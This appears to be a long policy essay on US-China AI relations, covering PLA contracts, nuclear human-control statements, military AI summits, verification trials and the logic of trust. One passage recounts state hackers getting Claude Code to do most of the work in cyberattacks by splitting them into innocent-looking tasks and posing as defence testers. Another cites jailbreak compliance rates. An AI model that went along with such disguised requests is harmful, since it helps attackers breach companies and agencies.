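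*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who wins AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). CSET's researchers collected 2,857 award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. They researched the 338 that had won two or more and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are firms that report no state ownership. Most of these vendors are small and were founded after 2010.

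Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the military, but close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors. Army Recognition reports that these vendors won 764 contracts, although the state-owned groups still dominate by value.

Of the 1,560 winners, 1,222, or 78 per cent, appear only once in two years of notices. Many Chinese organisations have therefore sold some AI to the PLA, but most seem to do so rarely. It is an exaggeration to say either that the whole Chinese technology industry works for the PLA or that private Chinese companies have nothing to do with it.

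Defense One (2025) gives the example of JOUAV, which sells drones that take off vertically and AI software that combines data from heat sensors. A fishing crew without military training could use them to find ships at night, well beyond the horizon. The navy could buy these products, so nobody would have to order JOUAV to reveal its secrets.

The contracts mostly show ordinary purchases of this kind. They can't show whether a laboratory informally shares research with the army, which is the fear that matters most for an AI agreement. But the army can get many Chinese models without secret help. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models for anyone to download.

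Military-civil fusion becomes a more serious problem if an agreement applies only to companies. If both countries told their AI companies to stop training larger models but left military laboratories free to continue, China could move engineers and chips from a company to an army institute without breaking any rule. The United States could do something similar with the Pentagon, but American engineers can refuse such work more easily. The agreement would therefore have to cover every developer, including military ones.

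Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher, thinks Washington has a "limited ability" to constrain China's military modernisation because the PLA draws on a wide range of technologies. CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI* quotes him on the choice between investing more at home, adding sanctions and preserving some cooperation, where he sees a lot of momentum behind "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". If sanctions can do so little to stop the PLA from buying AI, refusing to sign a safety agreement would do even less.

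### Surveillance, censorship and espionage

Anthropic's *2028* gives the most detailed argument about repression. It points to Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies have combined face recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest everyone else, and some of those people may refuse. Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove this limit. The paper also says Chinese exports of surveillance technology help autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent, but it gives no figures for them.

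Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about its predictions. But its description of Xinjiang is much easier to accept, because journalists and human rights groups have documented the surveillance there for years. The Chinese government built most of that system before modern chatbots existed. Facial recognition cameras don't need a frontier model, so a limit on frontier models wouldn't stop them.

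Frontier AI could make repression considerably worse by adding the ability to interpret what people write. A censor with a good language model can search millions of private messages for criticism that avoids forbidden words, which would otherwise take an enormous staff.

Chinese state hackers have apparently begun to use frontier models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 companies and government agencies worldwide. The hackers split the attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important points in each attack.

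Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. If the account is right, it supports the fear that Chinese spies will use whatever AI they can get. But they got it from an American company, so a limit on Chinese laboratories wouldn't have prevented these attacks, though better safeguards at Anthropic might have. Spying on a foreign ministry also wouldn't have broken the 2015 promise on commercial hacking.

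### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The clearest case of both governments accepting a principle for military AI concerns nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. China did so on 16 November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific summit and both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

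The two leaders' statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and leaves out conventional missiles, drones and cyberattacks. They did not sign a treaty, create inspections or define human control. AI could still study satellite images for signs of an attack, rank possible targets and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might have little else to go on, even though a human would formally still be in control.

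Russia did not join, though it had an obvious opportunity on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) does not mention AI or human control.

McGuire expects nothing similar for other military uses of AI. He writes that nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one" because he can think of no other case in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Neither country wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but both want the faster drones and better targeting that AI could provide.

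MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, are more hopeful because they expect less. They regard the statement as an announcement of parallel policies, not an agreement. In their view, each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other decided, so the diplomats only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. They think other understandings could follow this model.

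McGuire and the Brookings writers, MacCarthy and Schonander, both describe China as having given up nothing it wanted to keep. McGuire concludes that Americans can learn little from the statement about whether China would accept a real constraint, and MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that it is too early to seek one in the dialogue.

Announcing what each side already does can still be useful. If American officers feared that Chinese missiles might launch automatically after a false alarm, they would feel more pressure to strike first in a crisis. A Chinese statement that its missiles cannot launch automatically would reduce that pressure if the officers believed it, though they could not check it.

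Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting seems to contradict McGuire. If Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in all major military actions, nuclear weapons are no longer the only weapons covered by such an agreement. But the Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions, and VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement.

Even if Bessent is right, each army could keep most of the advantages of AI if a single approval covered a whole operation. Liao warns that unless someone defines which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The Shenzhen understanding is not good evidence against McGuire's view, but a written list of such decisions would be if it included some that slowed both armies down.

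### The summits on military AI

Since 2023 governments have also discussed military AI at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action".

In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration of 20 principles at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed it, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for the people who operate the systems. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process,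 said some governments were uncomfortable with such concrete policies even though the declaration wasn't binding.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to fall behind their enemies. He added that Russia and China were moving very fast. But Ukraine signed the declaration while fighting a war against Russia, so its government evidently didn't think the principles would hurt it much on the battlefield. The American refusal to sign also makes it harder to argue that Washington is restraining itself while Beijing is not.

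### What an agreement would change

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that China's military and police would keep using AI. No prominent proposal for a safety agreement would end those uses. Their continued use is an argument against an agreement only if the agreement would make matters worse than having none.

Suppose the Chinese army would have 1,000 AI-guided drones in 2028 without an agreement. If it would also have 1,000 with one, the drones would still be a danger to Taiwan, but the agreement wouldn't have added to it. If the agreement freed engineers who then helped the army build 1,100, the harm from the agreement would be the extra 100 drones.

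An agreement could make China's military and authoritarian uses of AI a bigger problem by holding back the American equivalents, freeing Chinese resources for military or police work, or persuading Americans to keep quiet about what China does. How likely this is depends on the agreement's terms.

| Agreement | Would it hold back American forces? | Would it free Chinese resources? | Would it buy American silence? |
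|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | No | No | Unlikely |
| Testing standard | Only if military models had to pass | No, since testing uses resources | Perhaps, if Chinese companies used the results in advertising |
| Pause | Yes, if it covered military models | Yes, chips and engineers | Perhaps, if Washington feared that China would leave |

#### A hotline

The case against a hotline is very weak. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects it to deal with incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, VOA reports. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. China is very unlikely to use the hotline to confess to its own attack, but the United States doesn't depend on such confessions.

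Sisson wants both leaders to learn quickly of any incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons. In such a case, the hotline would make a military use of AI less dangerous without restricting it. Even McGuire thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. At the first official dialogue, in Geneva, the Americans still complained about China's misuse of AI.

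#### A testing standard

A standard for civilian releases would not stop the Pentagon from building weapons. It might delay the public release of American companies' models, but the government could still use them earlier. Chinese companies would have to use time and chips on the required tests, which would leave them slightly less to offer the Chinese army.

The tests would do little to protect anyone from the PLA. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a common trick got DeepSeek's R1-0528 model to comply with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A shared standard might push Chinese developers to fix this, which would make their models less useful to criminals. But anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and an army could also order a version without them.

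A more reasonable worry is that an agreement could make Chinese surveillance products look respectable. A Chinese company might sell a surveillance system to a foreign police force and advertise that its model had passed a test the United States helped write. Chinese officials also tend to count illegal content among the dangers of AI, and in China that includes political speech. If the shared tests covered such speech, American experts would be helping to improve Chinese censorship.

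The two governments can avoid most of this by testing for only a few dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. None of these requires a judgement about what people may say. The standard could also forbid companies from presenting a pass as official approval of their products, although Washington would have trouble enforcing that rule when Chinese companies sell abroad.

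#### A pause

The fear is most justified for a pause in training new models, because a pause could make things worse in all three ways. Chinese companies would no longer need some of their chips once they stopped training larger models. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million frontier chips to China. If 30 per cent of them are now used to train new models (a figure chosen only for illustration), a pause would free 330,000, which the government could use to run existing models for the army or the police.

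If the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China and uses the same share of it for training, a pause would free the equivalent of more than five million such chips in the United States. The PLA would therefore gain no advantage over the Pentagon, provided the Pentagon used its share of the freed chips. A dissident in Xinjiang would still be worse off if the police got more chips, however many the Americans had. But the police may not need them, since face recognition runs on much cheaper hardware.

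Opponents often overlook that a pause would also deny both governments better models. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make surveillance cheaper and more pervasive, and thinks a government could turn a new model into a military capability within weeks. If so, a pause that China kept would delay some of the worst uses of AI in China. Anyone who expects the next models to transform repression can't also believe that stopping them would make no difference. They can reasonably doubt that China would comply, but then their main concern is cheating.

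The effect of a pause on American forces depends largely on whether it covers military models. If it does, the Pentagon loses the chance to turn America's greater computing power into better models, while the PLA can continue the small, practical projects that appear in its contracts. American forces could continue their own such projects, including the new command's drones, but they would probably give up more because they had more to gain from the next models. If the pause exempts the military, the Pentagon loses less, but China can use military-civil fusion to continue the paused research under that exemption. I expect most American officials would find both versions hard to accept.

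The more Washington values the agreement, the greater the risk that it will stay silent about Chinese abuses. If it came to depend on a pause, Beijing could threaten to leave whenever Congress considered sanctions over Xinjiang. Trump's government has shown some willingness to put summits before pressure on China, as when his efforts to win over Xi delayed action on chips. In Shenzhen he also joined Xi and Putin in declaring that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction and in stressing the immunity of state officials. AI talks don't explain that declaration, because Trump had his own quarrel with the court. An administration with little interest in criticising other governments will stay quiet even without an AI agreement. One that cares about human rights can raise them while negotiating, as Ronald Reagan did when he discussed the treatment of Soviet dissidents with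 Mikhail Gorbachev during negotiations on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

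## Which fears dialogue could test and which it could not

According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that the SI Dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Some American fears about China may be such misunderstandings. Others would remain after any number of meetings, because they are about what China might do years from now or about how much Americans value staying ahead.

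Dialogue can test a fear if talks could produce evidence that would change the mind of someone who holds it. A senator who believes that Chinese companies never test their models for dangerous abilities might reconsider if Chinese engineers described their tests in detail, including some that their models had failed. Talks would not change the mind of a senator who believes that China is hiding a data centre, because an honest delegation and a lying one would both deny it.

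The table applies this test to ten claims from the debate.

| Kind of claim | Claim | What might change a believer's mind | Could talks supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact that talks can reveal | Chinese developers don't test for dangerous capabilities | Detailed accounts of tests, including failures | Largely |
| Fact that talks can reveal | Chinese officials don't understand how people could lose control of AI | Good answers to questions they had not prepared for | Yes |
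| Fact that talks can reveal | China will use the dialogue only to complain about chips | What its delegates raise at the next few meetings | Yes |
| Fact that needs intelligence or trials | China could not keep up without American models | Its progress after American companies restrict access | No |
| Fact that needs intelligence or trials | Nobody can verify a cap on training | A joint trial in which inspectors look for undeclared computing | Only by arranging the trial |
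| Fact that needs intelligence or trials | China has a secret frontier programme | A long and thorough search that finds nothing | No |
| Commitment problem | China would break out of a pause once it could win | Terms that leave it little to gain by leaving | Only by negotiating the terms |
| Commitment problem | A later leader would abandon the agreement | Penalties that would still apply to a successor | Only by negotiating them |
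| Assumption | Any Chinese offer is tactical | Nothing, unless the believer can name an offer that a tactical China would not make | No |
| Value | American primacy matters more than lowering a shared risk | A different view of what matters | No |

People often make several of these claims at once. McGuire, for example, writes that an agreement would be impossible to verify and that China is unlikely to abide by it. Engineers could investigate the first claim, but the second is partly a commitment problem. Evidence about China will not refute people who put American primacy first, because their position doesn't rest on a mistake about China. It would still help if they stated that priority, because others could then stop trying to satisfy them with inspections.

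### Promises that nobody can make today

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is so costly that both sides would usually do better to settle. Sometimes each side hides its strength or its resolve, and better information might help. But states can also face a commitment problem, in which one of them cannot make a credible promise, even a sincere one, because it may later have reason to break it. A rising state may promise to show restraint once it is strong, but its declining rival knows that nobody will be able to enforce the promise.

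A pause could create the same problem. Suppose the two countries will divide 100 points of advantage from AI. If they race now, the United States expects 70 points and China 30, but each loses 10 points by racing, which leaves them with 60 and 20. If they pause, China will use the time to build chips, and both know that it could then insist on 50. Chinese leaders sincerely offer to settle for 35 anyway, which would leave the United States 65, so both countries would do better than by racing. But after the pause, those leaders or their successors could still take 50. American officials expect this, so they choose to race and get 60 rather than pause and get 50.

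Neither side in this example misunderstands the other, so getting to know each other better would not help, but different terms might. If the pause also limited chipmaking enough that the United States could still expect 62 points at the end, pausing would be better for it than racing. Frequent inspections also help by limiting how far the balance can shift before anyone notices. If China gained one month on the United States for each month it cheated, quarterly inspections that always caught cheating would limit its gain to three months, which a country with an eight-month lead could absorb.

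Beijing also has to worry about whether Washington would keep its side of a deal. Washington could offer Nvidia chips in return for limits on Huawei, then cut off the supply once Huawei had fallen behind.

### How a belief about a rival becomes fixed

A strategic prior is a belief about a rival that someone holds before seeing the evidence in a particular case and uses to interpret that evidence. Everyone needs some prior, because a single Chinese statement means little to a person who knows nothing else about China. A prior becomes a problem when the person holding it would treat anything China said as confirmation.

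*The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) starts from the idea that leaders act on their image of a situation rather than on the situation itself. Holsti coded thousands of public assertions about the Soviet Union by John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Dulles saw Soviet policy as more hostile in some periods than in others, but his judgement that the Soviet Union was bad hardly changed. When Soviet policy seemed friendlier, he tended to conclude that the country was weaker or that its plans had failed.

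In May 1956, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and told reporters that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Political scientists call this way of seeing an enemy the "inherent bad faith" image. People who hold it take the enemy's threats as evidence of its true nature and its concessions as evidence of weakness or a plot.

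Holsti's study is a warning about how Dulles reasoned, but it doesn't prove that he was wrong about Soviet aims, since a fixed belief can still be correct. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary six months after the announcement, and Dulles's public statements may not show everything he thought in private.

Americans could follow the same pattern when they judge Chinese delegations. McGuire took China's decision to send diplomats to Geneva as a sign that it wanted technology, not safety. If China sends engineers to the next round, a suspicious American could say they have come to collect secrets. Someone who would see bad intentions in either delegation can't learn anything about China's intentions from which one it sends. They could guard against this by writing down before the meeting which kind of delegation would count in China's favour.

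McGuire expects China to comply under enough pressure, so his own view is more open to evidence than the claim that any Chinese offer is tactical, which allows no such exception.

Public statements by Chinese experts cannot settle the matter, because they commit China to nothing. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects some of them. Just before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". A sceptic may suspect that he said this because of the summit, but Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had already called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February, and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for official talks in Davos in January.

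These experts' objections are slightly more informative, because people who only wanted to soothe Americans would probably not have raised them. Cai Cuihong writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States designs alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

### Spirals and deterrence

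In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compares two accounts of how conflicts get worse. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each sees the other's defences as preparations for attack and adds to its own. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand, and it pushes harder whenever its rival looks weak. Reassurance works in the first case but encourages the expansionist state to push harder in the second.

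Someone who accepts the spiral model would worry that American export controls frighten Beijing into racing faster, while someone who accepts the deterrence model would worry that relaxing those controls would show China that pressure on Washington works. The spiral model can explain China's draft export rules of October as self-protection against American controls, and the deterrence model can explain them as an attempt to gain leverage over other countries.

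People therefore tend to choose a model based on what they already believe about China's aims. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis complained that writers who saw the Cold War as a spiral had largely assumed that the Soviet Union was content with the status quo, and had ignored cases in which the use of power had worked. The same complaint applies to anyone who assumes today that China would, or would not, relax if Washington did.

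A small concession can sometimes help show which view of China's motives is right. Suppose the United States used the new incident channel to report an embarrassing accident that it could have kept quiet. Chinese officials who mostly want security might report one of their own within a few months, while officials looking for weakness might press for more details and offer nothing. A single trial would prove little, since bureaucratic caution could also explain silence, but ten trials would be harder to explain away. The United States could run these trials without slowing its AI development.

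### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose the two countries sign an agreement with checks that catch cheating 70 per cent of the time in a given year and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. A year would pass without an alarm 30 per cent of the time if China were cheating and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Such a year is three times as likely if China is complying, so an observer who sees one should cut the odds of cheating to a third of what they were.

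An American who began with a 20 per cent suspicion had odds of 1 to 4, which fall to 1 to 12, or about 8 per cent. One who began at 95 per cent had odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 19 to 3, or about 86 per cent. The table shows how suspicion continues to fall if each year is independent of the others, and how much a single alarm in the first year would raise it.

| Starting suspicion | Chance the observer gives the checks of catching cheating | After one quiet year | After three quiet years | After an alarm in year one |
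|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 8% | 1% | 64% |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 41% | 99% |
| 95% | 20% | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| 95% | 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The person in the second row is very suspicious but can learn. After three quiet years, she sees a 59 per cent chance that China is honest. In the worked example earlier, restraint made sense for the United States only if that chance was at least 67 per cent, or 33 per cent if it could catch cheating early. So she would now accept an agreement with early detection but not one without it.

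The person in the last row thinks that a cheating China would show no more signs of cheating than an honest one, so no number of years without such signs will reassure him. His reaction is rational, and it is correct if the checks are really that poor. He and the woman in the second row began with the same suspicion of China but disagree about the checks, and engineers could help settle that disagreement.

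A programme that escapes the checks in its first year has probably found a weakness in them and may escape again in the second, so quiet years are not fully independent in practice. If the same 30 per cent of secret programmes always escaped, three quiet years would reassure people no more than one. Varying the checks from year to year would help more than repeating them. Three years is also a long time in AI, so an agreement would have to produce useful evidence much faster.

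Regular contact could help most with false alarms. Even an honest China would have about a 27 per cent chance of setting off at least one over three years. An alarm in the second year would send the person whose suspicion had fallen to 8 per cent back up to 37 per cent. If American and Chinese experts already had a way to examine an odd reading together, they might clear it up before politicians on both sides committed to an explanation.

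### Signals that cost something

Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), examines how a trustworthy state can convince a suspicious rival that it can be trusted. The state has to send a costly signal, a gesture that a state planning to exploit the rival wouldn't make because it would lose too much. A promise isn't enough, because an exploiter would make the same promise.

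Suppose an American thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China wants to exploit an agreement. If a trustworthy China would make some gesture 80 per cent of the time and an exploitative one only 20 per cent of the time, seeing the gesture should lower his estimate to 20 per cent. If both would make it 80 per cent of the time, his estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

To be reassuring, a concession has to set back the plans that worry the other side. Dulles could dismiss the Soviet cut of 1.2 million men in 1956 because it did little to reduce the Soviet nuclear threat. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a smaller cut of 500,000, but it included tank divisions in Eastern Europe that the Soviet Union would have needed to invade the West. China could send a similar signal about AI by letting foreigners count Huawei's chips at the factory, or by reporting a loss of control at a Chinese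 laboratory before anyone else found out. Either would require China to give something up, which a statement that it takes safety seriously would not.

The effect of a costly signal also depends on who receives it. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Reassuring signals changed beliefs most among the people who had needed reassurance least, so opinion became more divided. If this also holds for China, a Chinese concession could reassure Americans who already favoured an agreement without changing its opponents' minds.

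*Quick on the Draw* describes another survey experiment, on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents treated the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. This may be sensible, since missing a threat can do more harm than missing a chance for peace, but it means that one hostile act can cancel several friendly ones. If Chinese hackers broke into an American laboratory during the talks, the break-in would probably affect opinion more than a year of useful meetings.

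Both experiments tested members of the public. Officials know more about China and have access to intelligence, but knowledge can also make people better at defending what they already believe.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the case of nuclear testing, scientists turned a political argument about verification into a set of measurements. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban, and it said the Soviet Union had probably violated a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotonnes.

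In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. The American government took no part. By July American seismologists were working at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, and two more stations followed. Many people in Washington had assumed that the Soviet Union would never let Americans put instruments so close to the site.

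The stations had no Soviet tests to record at first because Gorbachev's moratorium was still in force, so the scientists measured background noise and studied how vibrations travelled through the local rock. In September 1987 they recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes, tiny compared with most nuclear tests. The old, cold rock of Kazakhstan carried vibrations very well, so instruments inside the Soviet Union could detect small explosions that distant stations might miss.

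The rock also mattered to the accusation of cheating. Americans had learned to judge the size of an explosion from tests in Nevada, where hotter rock deep underground weakens the signal. Suppose that making an explosion ten times larger raises its magnitude by 0.75, and that the same explosion measures 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An analyst using the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet tests by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and would mistake a legal test of 150 kilotonnes for an illegal one of about 440. American analysts already corrected for some of this difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

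When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. The private project could show how well the equipment worked in Kazakhstan, but it could not measure the explosions that mattered most to Washington.

The two governments went further in 1988 with their Joint Verification Experiment. They exploded one nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August and another near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and experts from both countries measured each explosion. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, lowering a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they calculated the explosion's power from the speed of the crushing. Seismologists could use this figure to check their formulas for estimating an explosion's power from readings at distant stations.

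The governments then agreed on detailed verification rules for the 1974 treaty. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in September 1990, sixteen years after President Nixon signed it.

These experiments tested whether Soviet leaders would allow American instruments into the country, whether seismometers in Kazakhstan could detect small explosions, and whether Americans had judged the size of Soviet tests correctly. They did not test whether the Soviet Union would cheat when nobody was measuring, or whether it had a secret site elsewhere. They also did not address the Reagan administration's other objection to a complete test ban, that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

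American and Chinese experts could run a similar trial for AI without agreeing to slow down. Each country might prepare a small data centre, declare some of the training it did there and conceal the rest. Inspectors from the other country would estimate the total computing from power use and network traffic, then check their estimate against a sealed record of what had been run. Finding 19 out of 20 undeclared runs would weaken R Street's argument that AI has no equivalent to a ship's tonnage, while finding only 8 would weaken the case for a treaty.

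Universities could hold the first round with old chips and public models, much as the environmental group used its seismometers before the governments joined in. The results would give both governments a much better estimate of the detection rate, which was only assumed to be 70 per cent in the example above. The results would not show that China was honest, since its engineers would know they were taking part in a test.

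### What Americans could learn across the table

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. The two countries meet to exchange warnings about new threats and ways of testing for them, and to learn what precautions the other is taking. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

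This approach largely avoids the kind of exploitation that most worries Washington, because neither country's restraint depends on the other's. An American company would test whether a model can help someone make bioweapons because the test protects Americans, and it would still be worth running if China didn't run one. MacCarthy and Schonander support the idea for much the same reason. They want regular contact between technical experts in government, without bargaining over what each side will do in return.

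Parallel safety does less to reduce dangers that a country would accept in order to stay ahead. If American companies would slow down only alongside Chinese companies, independent decisions in the two countries will not produce a slowdown. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough.

Americans can't just believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but he writes that in conversation it "often becomes abundantly clear" whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. He wants Americans to gain confidence in how well China understands the technology without trusting its intentions. Without any information, he says, leaders in both countries will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

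This is believable for technical subjects. Unlike a diplomat with a prepared statement, an engineer who has spent a year testing whether a model can escape human control will know which tests gave misleading results, how much the work cost and what still doesn't work. But the details that prove expertise, such as how to draw out a model's hidden ability, are often risky to share. Americans may have to ask about failures and decisions instead. The answer to "When did you last delay a model, and who decided?" would reveal a lot about a safety programme but not how to build anything.

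McGuire thinks dialogue could prepare for later negotiations, but that only pressure or a crisis would change how Beijing sees AI safety. In September, after the Washington summit, he said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA.

He and Sheehan can both be right, because understanding a danger is different from being willing to give something up to avoid it. Chinese officials might describe loss of control accurately and still decide that falling further behind the United States was worse. Through talks, an American who thought these officials had never considered the matter could learn that they had, but he could not learn what they would choose when a new model was ready and their rivals were ahead.

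McGuire cites the Cold War to support his view. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the two countries signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of it. The crisis clearly made a difference, but American and Soviet scientists had already met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Both countries had also signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allows inspections there. Leaders may need a crisis before they will act, but they can act faster afterwards if experts have already done the technical work.

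The Kazakhstan project doesn't settle the argument. McGuire could point out that it followed years of American military pressure, and that the Soviet Academy signed the agreement a month after the Chernobyl disaster. But Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing eight months before Chernobyl, and many historians partly credit his policies to ideas from Soviet and Western scientists.

China's domestic rules are better evidence against the strongest version of McGuire's claim. Sheehan notes that over the past four years Beijing has built the world's most detailed system of AI regulation, in which companies must register and test their models. Beijing started with controls on information, then added labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for AI agents. It did this without American pressure or an AI disaster. Beijing has shown that it will restrain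 Chinese companies for its own reasons, but it has not shown that it would limit frontier models while trying to catch up.

### Track II talks and staged reassurance

Unofficial talks have gone on for years, but American participants have published little about what they learned. Many of these meetings have rules against revealing who said what. Sheehan gives no example of a conversation in which China's seriousness became clear.

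Most of what is public about the dialogues concerns language and priorities, such as the different meanings of safety noted in Geopolitechs. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, who have met since 2019, worked on a shared glossary because the two sides used the same AI terms to mean different things.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement setting "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The signers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, one of China's best-known computer scientists. The statement is good evidence that some leading Chinese researchers share American worries about losing control of AI, but weak evidence about the Chinese government, which did not sign, and about the engineers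 at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI who would have to follow the red lines.

People who choose to attend a safety meeting are also likely to care more about safety than their colleagues do. An American who met twenty worried Chinese scientists could overestimate how much Chinese laboratories care about safety. A Chinese visitor who met only American safety researchers would make the same mistake about Silicon Valley.

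A government could also fake reassurance. It might send sincere scientists abroad and ignore their advice at home, or coach officials to give the answers Americans hope to hear. Suppose an American thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Chinese officials have no real testing programme. Suppose also that officials with a programme would sound convincing 90 per cent of the time, and well-coached officials without one 40 per cent of the time. After a convincing meeting, he should lower his estimate that there is no programme to about 31 per cent. If unexpected questions reduced the share of officials without a programme who sounded convincing to 10 per cent, he should lower his estimate to 10 per cent.

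How officials organise the talks therefore affects how much anyone can learn from them. Americans could put the same question to people from different Chinese agencies, or ask at one meeting for the results of work that China described at the last. Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, says that a senior political figure on the Chinese side would help only if both countries also brought "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". Without experts in the room to ask good follow-up questions, officials could more easily give staged answers.

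Sam Bresnick of CSET calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "low-hanging fruit", according to VOA. The two governments could have that conversation even if all of McGuire's doubts about an agreement were justified.

### Whether verification changes American minds

A survey could estimate how many American opponents of an agreement would accept one with good inspections. Researchers would describe an agreement to two random groups, mention inspections to only one of them, and compare the answers. No public survey of voters or officials seems to have done this for an AI agreement with China.

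The closest evidence concerns weapons. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults. Respondents read arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. One opposing argument was that restraint could give America's enemies an advantage. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74 per cent supported the treaty in the end, including 75 per cent of Republicans.

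At least a third of respondents must therefore have found an argument against the treaty convincing and supported it anyway. Evidently, many Americans can take the fear of exploitation seriously and still support a treaty. But every respondent considered a treaty with an enforcement agency, so the survey cannot show how many would have opposed a treaty without such an agency. Support had also fallen from 81 per cent the year before.

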